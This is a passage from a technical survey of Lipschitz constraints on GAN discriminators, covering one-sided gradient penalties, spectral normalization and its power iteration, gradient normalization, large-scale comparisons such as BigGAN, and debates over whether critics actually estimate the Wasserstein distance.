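First, the result applies to lines between points that an optimal transport plan pairs, whereas WGAN-GP pairs real and generated images at random. For example, if two generated points are at the bottom corners of a unit square and two real points are at the top corners, the optimal plan moves each generated point straight up. The optimal critic must rise by 1 along each vertical side, but it can't rise at that rate along both diagonals, which random pairing also samples. The result therefore doesn't justify a target of 1 on the diagonals. The example doesn't prove that the target does harm, though, because a critic that outputs a point's height is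 optimal here and has a gradient norm of 1 everywhere.

Second, the optimal critic need not be differentiable. If the real data sit at 0 and the generated data are split equally between −1 and 1, an optimal critic is $f^*(x)=1-|x|$, which has a sharp peak at 0. A smooth approximation has to flatten out at the top, which increases the two-sided penalty. A ReLU network can form the peak exactly, but only if it places a corner at 0. Petzka and colleagues showed that an optimal critic is not differentiable at any point that the optimal transport plan links to others in two different directions.

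They proposed keeping only the upper half of the penalty:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[\max(0,\;\|\nabla_{\hat x} f(\hat x)\|-1)^2\big]$$

With $\lambda=10$, the critic $f(x)=0.5x$ has a two-sided penalty of $10\times(0.5-1)^2=2.5$ and a one-sided penalty of 0. For $f(x)=3x$, both penalties are $10\times(3-1)^2=40$. The extra 2.5 isn't needed to make the first critic steeper, because the rest of its loss already falls as the slope grows, as long as it scores real data above generated data on average.

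On the Swiss Roll, the two-sided penalty produced neither a good critic nor a good generator with $\lambda=10$, but did better with $\lambda=1$. The one-sided penalty worked with $\lambda=10$ and gave almost the same results with $\lambda=100$. In 20 repeated runs with $\lambda=5$, the critic's loss swung widely around zero under the two-sided penalty and fell smoothly under the one-sided one. Petzka and colleagues also estimated the Wasserstein distance without using the critic, by finding the matching between 500 real and 500 generated points with the smallest total distance. This estimate was smaller and steadier with the one-sided penalty.

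On CIFAR-10, they used the same networks and settings as Gulrajani and colleagues and recorded the best Inception score in each case:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Two-sided | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.78 | 8.02 |
| 5 | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| 10 | 7.84 | 7.99 |
| 100 | 7.55 | 7.82 |
| 200 | 7.47 | 7.72 |

The one-sided penalty scores higher in every row, but its lead at $\lambda=5$ is smaller than the variation between sets of images from the same model, which is about 0.04 to 0.12. That variation does not measure how much the scores would differ in a second training run. When the models were given category labels and $\lambda=10$ was used, the two-sided penalty scored higher, with 8.54 against 8.46.

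Gulrajani and colleagues had tried the one-sided version too, on 174 random architectures. They report that the two-sided penalty scored higher in 100 trials and the one-sided penalty in 77, a difference they call statistically insignificant. The counts add up to 177, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. They thought the one-sided penalty would likely do better in some settings.

Measurements by Petzka and colleagues may explain why the choice between one-sided and two-sided penalties matters so little at moderate weights. During training on CIFAR-10 with $\lambda=5$, slopes below 1 contributed almost nothing to the two-sided penalty, so it acted much like a one-sided penalty. With $\lambda=100$, these slopes contributed more, and the scores were lower.

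## 2018: spectral normalization

A gradient penalty, one-sided or two-sided, limits the critic's slope only at the points it samples, and those points move as the generator learns. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method meant to limit the slope at every possible input with little computation. Spectral normalization divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

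Spectral normalization doesn't depend on the Wasserstein distance. Miyato and colleagues kept the sigmoid of the original GAN and limited the Lipschitz constant of its input, the score $f$. For an optimal discriminator, this score is $\log p_{\text{data}}(x)-\log p_g(x)$, and its gradient can be arbitrarily large, as in the example of two normal distributions.

### From one layer to the whole network

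The spectral norm of a matrix $W$ is

$$\|W\|_2=\max_{h\neq 0}\frac{\|Wh\|}{\|h\|}$$

It equals the largest of the matrix's singular values, the factors by which $W$ stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions.

Suppose two inputs $h$ and $h'$ enter a layer that multiplies by $W$, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The bias cancels in the difference, so before the ReLU the two results are $\|W(h-h')\|$ apart, which is at most $\|W\|_2\,\|h-h'\|$. The ReLU can't move two numbers further apart, because its slope never exceeds 1. The distance between the two signals therefore grows by a factor of at most $\|W\|_2$ in each layer. For a network with $L$ layers,

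$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_2\Big)\,\|x-x'\|$$

If we divide every matrix by its spectral norm, each factor in the product becomes 1, so $f$ is 1-Lipschitz. The 512-by-512 layer in the clipping example had a spectral norm of 5.12 or about 0.45, depending on the signs of its weights. Spectral normalization sets it to 1 in both cases.

Training still updates the original matrix $W$, and the gradient passes through the division. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the divided matrix, then the gradient with respect to $W$ is

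$$\frac{1}{\|W\|_2}\big(g-\lambda\,u_1v_1^{\top}\big)$$

where $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the output and input directions of the greatest stretch. The number $\lambda$ is positive when the layer's output already points the way the update wants to push it. The second term then holds back growth in the direction that $W$ stretches most, which Miyato and colleagues say keeps a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction.

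### Power iteration

Computing every singular value at each update would be slow. Miyato and colleagues estimate only the largest one, by power iteration. For each matrix, the program keeps a vector $u$, which starts out random. At every update of the discriminator, it does the following:

1. Compute $W^{\top}u$ and scale the result to length 1. Call it $v$.
2. Compute $Wv$ and scale the result to length 1. This is the new $u$.
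3. Take $u^{\top}Wv$ as the estimate of $\|W\|_2$.
4. Divide $W$ by the estimate, compute the loss with the divided matrix, and update $W$.
5. Store $u$ for the next update.

Steps 1 and 2 together multiply $u$ by $WW^{\top}$, which scales each of its components by the square of a singular value, so the component with the largest singular value soon dominates. For example, if $W=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$, whose spectral norm is 2, and $u$ starts at $(0.6,\,0.8)$, the first pass estimates the norm as 1.904 and the second as 1.9996. One pass per update is enough in practice, because a single gradient step changes $W$ only slightly and the stored $u$ is already close to the right direction.

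Since $u$ and $v$ have length 1, the estimate cannot exceed the true spectral norm, so the divided matrix may stretch vectors by a factor slightly greater than 1. In the seven convolutional layers of a discriminator trained on CIFAR-10, the spectral norms after division mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05, though two layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training. Training took 10–20% longer than with a simpler normalization of the weights. On the larger images of STL-10, another photograph collection, it took only slightly longer than without normalization.

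### Convolutions and skip connections

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, so its weights form an array with four dimensions: output channels, input channels, filter height and filter width. Miyato and colleagues flatten this array into a matrix with one row per output channel and divide the weights by the spectral norm of that matrix.

The flattened matrix converts one patch of the image into the outputs at one position. The layer applies it at every position, and the patches overlap, so the layer can stretch an image more than the matrix stretches a patch. If a 3×3 filter moves one pixel at a time, each pixel belongs to as many as nine patches, and the layer's true spectral norm can be up to $\sqrt9=3$ times that of the flattened matrix. For a 4×4 filter that moves two pixels at a time, the factor is 2. The CIFAR-10 discriminator had four of these 3×3 layers and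 three of these 4×4 layers, so by this argument its Lipschitz constant is guaranteed to be at most $3^4\times2^3=648$, not 1. Miyato and colleagues mention the difference in a footnote and treat it as a fixed factor. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) computes the true norm by running power iteration with the convolution and its transpose in place of the two matrix products.

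Residual networks, which add a block's input to its output, weaken the guarantee further. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* points out that the sum of two 1-Lipschitz branches can be 2-Lipschitz, and that summing features over $s$ positions adds a factor of $\sqrt s$. *GraN-GAN* (Bhaskara, Aumentado-Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) puts the Lipschitz constant of one spectrally normalized residual discriminator at 1,024.

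### Results on images

Miyato and colleagues tried each method with several optimizer settings and reported its best scores. Besides the Inception score, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of an image classifier's internal features on real and generated images, and is better when lower. Two of the baselines were weight normalization, which scales each row of a weight matrix to length 1, and orthonormal regularization, which adds a penalty that pushes all the matrix's singular values towards 1.

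| Method | CIFAR-10 Inception score | CIFAR-10 FID | STL-10 Inception score | STL-10 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 6.41 | 42.6 | 7.57 | 64.2 |
| WGAN-GP | 6.68 | 40.2 | 8.42 | 55.1 |
| Weight normalization | 6.84 | 34.7 | 7.16 | 73.4 |
| Layer normalization | 7.19 | 33.9 | 7.61 | 75.6 |
| Orthonormal regularization | 7.40 | 29.0 | 8.56 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalization | 7.42 | 29.3 | 8.28 | 53.1 |

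On CIFAR-10, spectral normalization clearly beat the older methods but was no better than orthonormal regularization, which beat it on STL-10. Doubling the number of updates for spectral normalization closed the STL-10 gap in Inception score (8.69 against 8.67) but not in FID (47.5 against 44.2). Results also depended on the loss. The hinge loss does not reward the discriminator for raising a real image's score above 1 or lowering a generated image's score below −1. With this loss, spectral normalization reached an Inception score of 7.58 and an FID of 25.5 on CIFAR-10. With residual networks and the same loss, its Inception score was 8.22, against 7.92 for orthonormal regularization.

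Spectral normalization's clearest advantage was robustness to optimizer settings. Three of the six settings used a learning rate of 0.001, five to ten times the rates in the other three, and one of these high-rate settings also had high momentum. WGAN-GP failed to train good generators on either dataset with any of the high-rate settings, while spectral normalization still worked. The two methods can also be combined, and adding spectrally normalized weights with a learned scale to WGAN-GP raised its CIFAR-10 score from 6.68 to 7.20.

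The largest test used ImageNet, with 1,000 categories of roughly 1,300 pictures each, at 128×128 pixels, and gave the generator the category as an input. GANs with no normalization or with layer normalization collapsed early in training. GANs with orthonormal regularization stopped improving after about 20,000 updates, but those with spectral normalization kept improving and reached an Inception score of 21.1. Miyato and colleagues believed this was the first single generator and discriminator to produce decent images from the whole dataset. Images within a category also varied more than those of an earlier GAN, with an average similarity of 0.10 against about 0.25. That GAN differed in other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of spectral normalization on mode collapse.

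BigGAN and other large image GANs soon used the method, and it is still in use. For example, *Generating Heterogeneous 3D Geological Microstructures from 2D Images* (2026) applies it to every convolutional layer of a discriminator and adds a gradient penalty on real images.

Miyato and colleagues explained their results by the number of features a discriminator can use. Weight normalization fixes the sum of a matrix's squared singular values. With four rows the sum is 4, so the singular values could be 1, 1, 1, 1 or 2, 0, 0, 0. The second matrix responds twice as strongly to one direction and not at all to the others, and training a discriminator to respond strongly will push its weights towards such a matrix. Spectral normalization restricts only the largest singular value, so the others can grow without reducing it. After training, the singular values in the first five layers were concentrated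 on a few directions under weight clipping and weight normalization, and more evenly spread under spectral normalization. Orthonormal regularization instead gives every direction equal weight. Its scores fell when Miyato and colleagues widened the last layer, while those of spectral normalization did not.

### The slope that the product bound wastes

The product of spectral norms can greatly overstate a network's Lipschitz constant. Consider two linear layers:

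$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ each have spectral norm 2, so the bound on the Lipschitz constant of their product is 4. But $W_2W_1$ is the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Spectral normalization halves both matrices, so the composed map becomes 0.25 times the identity. A network of five such normalized pairs would shrink every input difference by a factor of about 1,000.

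The bound is exact only if both layers stretch the same direction the most. Bhaskara and colleagues proved this for two linear layers and noted that spectral normalization doesn't directly encourage this alignment. The loss may still favour alignment, because a steeper critic often separates real from generated images better. Wu, Shuai and colleagues (2021) showed in *Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* that adding a normalized layer never raises the constant and can lower it. They suspect that this is why spectrally normalized GANs tend to collapse with the Wasserstein loss.

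Multiplying a Wasserstein critic's output by a constant would correct a uniform loss of slope, but Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, found a problem that rescaling can't fix. A network must be linear if its gradient norm is 1 almost everywhere, its weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1, and its activation functions act on each neuron separately, never decrease and never have a slope above 1.

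No layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes backwards from the output, so it can reach the input with length 1 only if every layer preserves its length. A ReLU with a negative input sets its part of the gradient to zero. Every neuron that affects the output must therefore stay positive, and a ReLU that is always positive just passes its input through unchanged.

A Wasserstein critic needs slope 1 along the optimal transport lines, and it often needs a bend as well, like the peaked critic $1-|x|$ from the previous section. To build $|x|$ under the constraint, we could feed $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$ into two ReLUs and give both an output weight of $1/\sqrt2$. The result is $|x|/2$, which has the right shape but half the slope. For the two parallel lines, however, the optimal critic is linear, and a normalized network can represent it. *Lipschitz Constrained GANs via Boundedness and Continuity*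 (Liu and Qiu, 2018) therefore goes too far in claiming that a spectrally normalized critic can never reach the Wasserstein optimum.

Anil and colleagues replaced the ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so the gradient keeps its length. With the same two neurons, sorting produces $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$, and output weights of $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ give exactly $|x|$. The weight matrices must preserve length too, so Anil and colleagues push all their singular values to 1 with the Björck procedure. In its simplest form, each pass changes a singular value $s$ to $1.5s-0.5s^3$. Three passes take a value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

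They tested this by freezing trained GAN generators and using small fully connected critics to estimate the Wasserstein distance between generated and real images. Any 1-Lipschitz critic gives a lower bound on the distance (apart from sampling error), so a higher estimate is better. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two.

| Activation | Weight constraint | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
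| ReLU | spectral normalization | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| MaxMin | spectral normalization | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| ReLU | all singular values near 1 | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | all singular values near 1 | 2.16 | 2.08 |

The spectrally normalized ReLU critic found only about half the distance that the best critic in the table found. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function when the limit on the weights is based on sums of absolute values, but left the spectral norm case open. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proved a similar result for a family of residual networks. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) took up the same problem for convolutions.

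None of this shows that GroupSort improves image quality. Anil and colleagues trained some Wasserstein GANs with it but left a thorough study for later. Their requirement that all singular values equal 1 also conflicts with the finding by Miyato and colleagues that forcing this on a wide layer lowers image scores. Anil's group wanted an accurate distance and Miyato's wanted a useful gradient, and a critic that is good for one purpose can be mediocre for the other.

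### Exploding gradients, vanishing gradients and initialization

To explain why such a restrictive method trains good GANs, Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020), in *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, studied how the discriminator itself learns. A Lipschitz limit bounds the gradient with respect to the image, but the discriminator learns from the gradient with respect to its weights, which can still explode under a Lipschitz limit alone.

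Spectral normalization bounds this gradient as well. The gradient for one weight matrix is the product of the signal from the layers above and the values from the layers below. If no layer lengthens the vectors passing through it, the signal has length at most 1 and the values have length at most $\|x\|$. The gradient's norm is then at most $\|x\|$ for each matrix and $\sqrt L\,\|x\|$ for all $L$ matrices together. (The proof leaves out biases and uses gradients with respect to the normalized weights.) On handwritten digits, some layers of an unnormalized discriminator had extremely large gradients throughout training, while the gradients of a normalized one stayed below the bound.

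Vanishing gradients are the opposite risk, and here Lin and colleagues linked spectral normalization to LeCun initialization, an old method for choosing a network's starting weights. It draws them at random with variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each neuron, so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. Lin and colleagues proved that dividing a random matrix with independent, symmetrically distributed entries by its spectral norm gives weights with a variance of at most 1 over the larger of its two dimensions. For normally distributed weights, the variance is below this bound by at most a constant and a logarithmic factor. For example, the spectral norm of a random 512×512 matrix is about $2\sqrt{512}$ times the standard deviation of its entries, so the variance after division is about 1/2,048, a quarter of LeCun's 1/512.

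LeCun initialization sets the variance of the weights only at the start of training. On CIFAR-10, spectral normalization kept their variance below the bound throughout. Without normalization, the variance rose, the gradients shrank and the images got worse.

This account also explains why the strict version of spectral normalization did worse than the flattened version in experiments by Lin and colleagues. The strict version divides by a convolution's true spectral norm and so enforces the Lipschitz limit more faithfully, but its gradients vanished and its Inception score was lower. Its divisor is larger, so the weights end up too small. Multiplying each of its normalized matrices by 1.75 brought the scores and gradients close to those of the flattened version. Over seven layers, 1.75 compounds to about 50, so the two discriminators had very different guaranteed limits before the correction,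 and the looser limit worked better. The success of spectral normalization in GANs therefore can't come simply from keeping the Lipschitz constant at or below 1.

Lin and colleagues then tried to improve the method. They averaged the spectral norms of two flattenings, one by output channel and one by input channel, to control signals travelling in both directions. They also multiplied the normalized weights by a tuned constant.

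| Version | CIFAR-10 FID | STL-10 FID | CelebA (faces) FID | ImageNet FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 31.4 | 44.4 | 9.4 | 75.1 |
| With tuned constant | 29.3 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 73.2 |
| With averaged norms | 26.9 | 43.0 | 9.1 | 265.2 |
| With both | 26.9 | 42.9 | 9.1 | 69.0 |

The averaged norms alone failed on ImageNet because the gradients vanished again, and the constant fixed this. These gains fit the theory, but some of them may come from tuning an extra number that plain spectral normalization doesn't have. Lin and colleagues also found two separate ranges of good constants, which their theory doesn't explain. They acknowledge that their analysis covers any feed-forward network, although spectral normalization seems to help GANs far more than other networks, so the analysis is still missing something about adversarial training.

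The same problem of scale also occurs outside GANs. *NN-Based FeFET Compact Modeling for SPICE Simulation* (2026), which models a type of transistor with a neural network, reports that plain spectral normalization made the required output unreachable, and multiplies the last hidden layer by 2 and the output layer by 4.

### Normalizing the whole network at once

Instead of limiting each layer, one can divide the network's output by its own slope. Bhaskara and colleagues and Wu and colleagues developed this idea independently in 2021, under the name gradient normalization. The version in "GraN-GAN" replaces the score $f$ with

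$$g(x)=\frac{f(x)\,\|\nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear in each one, with a constant gradient there. Within a region, $g$ is simply $f$ divided by a constant, and its slope is just under 1. The layers are free to take any weights, so no slope goes to waste.

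But the slope of $f$ changes abruptly from one region to the next, and so does the number that divides $f$. Suppose $f(x)=x$ below $x=1$ and $f(x)=3x-2$ above it. The score $f$ is 1 on both sides of the boundary, but $g$ drops from 1 to 1/3. The limit therefore holds only within each region, and $g$ has no finite Lipschitz constant. Backpropagation uses only the slope of $g$ within a region, so the jumps don't affect the generator's updates. They would affect a prover trained by policy gradient, which learns from the differences between its samples' scores.

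Bhaskara and colleagues checked how much the jumps matter by moving real and generated images along the gradient and measuring the change in score. Even when they moved the images fairly far, the change per unit of distance stayed close to the chosen limit of 0.83. With the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10, gradient normalization reached an FID of 15.0, compared with 21.0 for spectral normalization. On 128×128-pixel images of faces, the FIDs were 9.4 and 14.3, respectively.

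Much of the advantage on faces disappeared when Bhaskara and colleagues tuned the Lipschitz limit of the spectrally normalized discriminator instead of leaving it at 1, which lowered its FID to 9.6. On bedrooms, the same tuning improved FID from 74.9 to 12.6, but with the hinge loss, changing the limit worsened FID from 13.2 to 67.3. They attribute this sensitivity to Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant. Changing the Lipschitz limit rescales the gradients, which changes how much the constant affects the step when gradients are tiny.

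Wu and colleagues divide by $\|\nabla f(x)\|+|f(x)|$ instead, which also keeps the score between −1 and 1. The slope then becomes

$$\left(\frac{\|\nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|+|f(x)|}\right)^2$$

If the score is nine times as large as the gradient norm, the slope is only 0.01. Wu and colleagues regard the small slope as a safeguard against exploding gradients from an overconfident discriminator, though it also gives the generator little to learn from. Both versions need second derivatives during training, as the gradient penalty does. Bhaskara and colleagues also found their version unstable with the Wasserstein loss. On larger images it sometimes diverged late in training, as did the methods they compared it with.

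## 2017 to 2022: controlled comparisons and competing explanations

The inventors of weight clipping, gradient penalties and spectral normalization mostly tested their own methods, with settings they chose. More neutral comparisons soon confirmed that constraining the discriminator helps, at least with larger networks. But they cast doubt on the original explanation that a constrained discriminator works well because it measures the Wasserstein distance.

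### Comparisons with equal tuning budgets

A GAN's results depend heavily on the learning rate, the momentum and the random starting weights, so one method can beat another just because its inventors tuned it for longer. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, gave seven kinds of GAN the same tuning budget and, with one exception, the same architecture. For each kind and each dataset, they tried 100 random combinations of settings and picked the one with the best FID. They then repeated that run 50 times with different starting weights. The table gives the mean FID and standard deviation, without outlier runs, for five of the seven.

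| GAN | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Non-saturating loss | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| WGAN with clipping | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |

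DRAGAN keeps the discriminator loss of the original GAN and adds a one-centred gradient penalty near the real images.

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any method consistently beats the non-saturating GAN of 2014, and found that a "bad" method with a large tuning budget can beat a "good" one with a small budget. Still, clipped WGAN matched or beat the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, and both WGAN and WGAN-GP were far ahead on faces. WGAN-GP was the worst of the five on digits, and DRAGAN's penalty helped only on faces. The settings that suited the non-saturating GAN on one dataset carried over well to the others, while WGAN was more sensitive to the choice of settings. The experiments used fairly small networks, and Lucic and colleagues warned that differences might grow with larger ones.

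Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, moved to deeper networks and, for faces and bedrooms, to 128×128-pixel images. Their main comparison kept the non-saturating loss and changed only the regularization, so it comes much closer to isolating the effect of a limit. They tried up to 24 combinations of settings from earlier papers, then 240 more that a program chose based on the results so far. The table shows the best FIDs from the preset combinations. Most are medians over five sets of starting weights, but the last two figures in the right-hand column come from single runs.

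| Discriminator | Images | No regularization | Best normalization | Best use of up to two methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 29.8 | 26.7 (spectral) | 26.2 (spectral, gradient penalty) |
| Convolutional | Faces | 66.4 | 31.1 (spectral) | 31.1 (gradient penalty only) |
| Convolutional | Bedrooms | 180.4 | 63.5 (spectral) | 63.5 (spectral only) |
| Residual | CIFAR-10 | 31.4 | 23.6 (spectral) | 23.0 (spectral, gradient penalty) |
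| Residual | Faces | 43.7 | 32.5 (layer) | 29.1 (layer, DRAGAN penalty) |
| Residual | Bedrooms | 161.0 | 70.3 (spectral) | 55.7 (layer, gradient penalty) |

Normalization helps modestly on CIFAR-10, but on bedrooms it turns a failed model into a mediocre one. Real bedroom photographs have an FID of 3.8. The advantage of combining methods is much less certain. The spectrally normalized residual network had a median FID of 70.3 on bedrooms, but its best run reached 48.9, well below the 55.7 of the only run that combined methods.

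Spectral normalization also required less tuning. In one comparison, reaching an FID below 100 with the gradient penalty took at least six combinations of settings, while spectral normalization did better with two. Kurach and colleagues recommend the non-saturating loss with spectral normalization as the default, and adding the gradient penalty if there is computing time to spare. They caution that no method fully solved the stability problem.

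They also found that differences in how researchers calculate FID can change the score by more than 10%, as much as many of the improvements papers report. *StudioGAN* (2022), a software library and benchmark with four losses and twelve regularization methods, also lists common practices that make comparisons unfair or impossible to reproduce.

### Gradient penalties without the Wasserstein loss

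The one-centred penalty is based on a property of the optimal Wasserstein critic that the optimal discriminator for the non-saturating loss lacks. If the penalty works by making the critic a better measure of distance, there is no reason to expect it to help with the non-saturating loss.

In *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), Fedus, Rosca and colleagues added the gradient penalties from WGAN-GP and DRAGAN to the non-saturating GAN. They tried 27 combinations of learning rates and noise dimensions on coloured digits, CIFAR-10 and faces. Both penalties made the results less sensitive to these settings and tended to improve the best results too. The penalized GANs performed about as well as WGAN-GP but trained much faster, because they used one discriminator update per generator update instead of five.

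The experiments also give some evidence that a limit on the discriminator reduces mode collapse but does not prevent it. The non-saturating GAN sometimes collapsed severely without a penalty. Collapse was rarer with either penalty, but each penalized version still collapsed on one of the three datasets. On faces, most runs of the non-saturating GANs, penalized or not, produced less variety than the real photographs. WGAN-GP came closer to the variety of the real photographs for more settings, but some of its runs produced images that did not look like faces at all, and these count as varied.

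Fedus and colleagues also tested the thought experiment with two parallel lines, which gradient descent on the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot solve. They trained an ordinary non-saturating GAN with no constraint on the discriminator, and the generated line moved onto the real one. The theory assumes the generator descends a divergence computed by a perfect discriminator. A real discriminator is a finite network that has had only a few updates, so its scores can slope towards the data even when the ideal discriminator's would not. The non-saturating loss then amplifies small slopes where scores are low.

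However, the plain GAN fitted the line less well when the surrounding space had more dimensions. The fit also got worse when the discriminator received 100 updates per generator update, which should bring the discriminator closer to its optimum. The gradient penalty helped in both cases.

### BigGAN and the price of stability

In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained BigGAN with two to four times as many parameters as earlier GANs and batches eight times as large. On ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, it raised the best Inception score from 52.5 to 166.5 and improved the best FID from 18.65 to 7.4. Training still collapsed, even though both the generator and the discriminator used spectral normalization. The collapse typically came after more than 100,000 updates, and image quality fell from its peak to its lowest value within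 a few hundred updates. Brock and colleagues used the weights saved shortly before the collapse.

To find a warning sign of collapse, they tracked the three largest singular values of every weight matrix before normalization. Most generator layers were well behaved, but in a few, usually including the first, the largest singular value grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. Limiting these values prevented the explosion but not the collapse, so the explosion looks more like a symptom than the cause. In the discriminator, the singular values grew slowly, with sudden spikes, and at the collapse they jumped but did not explode.

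They then tried R1, a gradient penalty that pushes the discriminator's slope on real images towards zero. At the recommended strength of 10, training no longer collapsed and the singular values became smoother, but the Inception score was 55, about 45% lower than without the penalty. At a strength of 1, the weakest setting that still prevented collapse, the score was 20% lower. Other ways of restraining the discriminator, such as dropout (randomly switching off some neurons during training), had the same effect. Brock and colleagues concluded that it was better to restrain the discriminator less and let training collapse late. This trade-off is specific to their set-up, since the same models stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of updates on a private collection of 292 million images.

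Two further tests show that the discriminator's steepness is only part of the problem. When Brock and colleagues froze the generator shortly before a collapse, the discriminator stayed stable. When they froze the discriminator instead, the generator collapsed immediately and drove the discriminator's loss from its normal range of 0 to 3 to above 300. A discriminator therefore has to keep learning to remain useful, even if its weights are well constrained. Brock and colleagues also found that, with every kind of regularization they tried, discriminators that had not collapsed classified more than 98% of their training images correctly but only 50–55% of held-out ones, no better than guessing.

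### Does the critic measure the Wasserstein distance?

The Wasserstein explanation also implies that a well-trained critic's score gap should be close to the true distance. In 2019, two groups reported cases where it was not. Pinetz, Soukup and Pock used small fixed sets of 500 images, and Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin used batches of images during training.

In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) removed one difficulty for the critic, the changing generator. They trained a WGAN-GP critic on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 300,000 updates instead of the usual five. The exact distance between the sets, which a standard optimization method can compute because they are finite, was 41.21. The critic's estimate, divided by the critic's steepest measured slope to correct for slopes above 1, was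 about a tenth of that. Changing the penalty weight, learning rate, batch size or architecture did not fix this.

Both sets came from the same collection, so much of the distance between them may reflect which photographs ended up in which set. A critic can measure that part only by memorizing photographs. However, Stanczuk and colleagues got a similar result with eight clusters of points in a plane, where 1,000 samples are enough to estimate the distance well. At the end of training, the true distance was 6.92 times the critic's corrected estimate.

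They also tested whether a more accurate distance estimate produces better images. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin had developed a critic with no Lipschitz limit. It uses the two-function version of Kantorovich's theorem, computing the second function from the first and the distances between images in the batch. On faces, this critic matched the exact distance between batches very closely, but the generator's images were blurry. WGAN-GP estimated the distance poorly, yet its faces looked realistic. WGAN-GP's loss also didn't fall as its faces improved, whereas the clipped critic's loss did fall with image quality in the original WGAN experiments.

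The distance between two batches is a misleading target because real images are far apart. In a $d$-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in each dimension, two random points are typically $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, but each is only about $\sqrt d$ from the mean. With $d=100$, these distances are 14.1 and 10. A generator that always outputs the mean can therefore produce a batch closer to a real batch than another real batch is. Matching each point to a nearby one reduces the distance between real batches only slightly, because in high dimensions nearly all pairs are about equally far apart. Stanczuk and colleagues found that the batch of means is closer above roughly 15 dimensions. On CelebA, a batch of identical average faces was closer to real batches than other real batches were, and a batch of blurry cluster centres was closer still.

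Larger batches can't realistically solve this. The estimate's error scales as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the dimension, so in 20 dimensions a tenfold improvement requires $10^{20}$ times as many samples. Stanczuk and colleagues also tried a modified distance that needs far fewer samples, and the faces stayed blurry. They attribute the blur to the underlying measure, which compares images pixel by pixel. By that measure, a slightly altered photograph can be further from the original than a picture of something else.

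Gradient penalties and spectral normalization also fail to reach the exact critic, for different reasons. The penalty biases the solution, even with the non-saturating loss. Once generated images match real ones, the ideal discriminator is flat, but the one-centred penalty with $\lambda=10$ is $10\times(0-1)^2=10$ for a flat discriminator. Spectral normalization leaves the loss unchanged but restricts the discriminator too much, as it did the ReLU critics that Anil and colleagues trained. If an accurate estimate of the distance doesn't produce good images, the resulting measurement errors matter little. The penalty's bias is still a concern, because it discourages the discriminator from settling at the equilibrium.

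### Smoothness as the explanation

A second explanation does not rely on the Wasserstein distance. It holds that any GAN trains better if its discriminator's output changes gradually with the input. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) argues that without a limit on this rate of change, the optimal discriminator's gradient is uninformative for most traditional GANs. For example, the least-squares GAN trains the discriminator to output 1 on real images and 0 on generated ones. At each point, the optimal output minimizes $p_{\text{data}}(D-1)^2+p_g D^2$. This gives the same $D^*$ as in the original GAN, which depends only on the two densities at that point. If a generated sample has no real data around it, $D^*$ near that sample does not depend on where the real data are.

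A Lipschitz constraint limits how quickly the discriminator's score can change between points. A high score at a real image therefore forces fairly high scores nearby, and the slope between them can guide the generator. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* reports that, in experiments on synthetic data without this constraint, the gradients of a least-squares GAN looked random and following them led to mode collapse.

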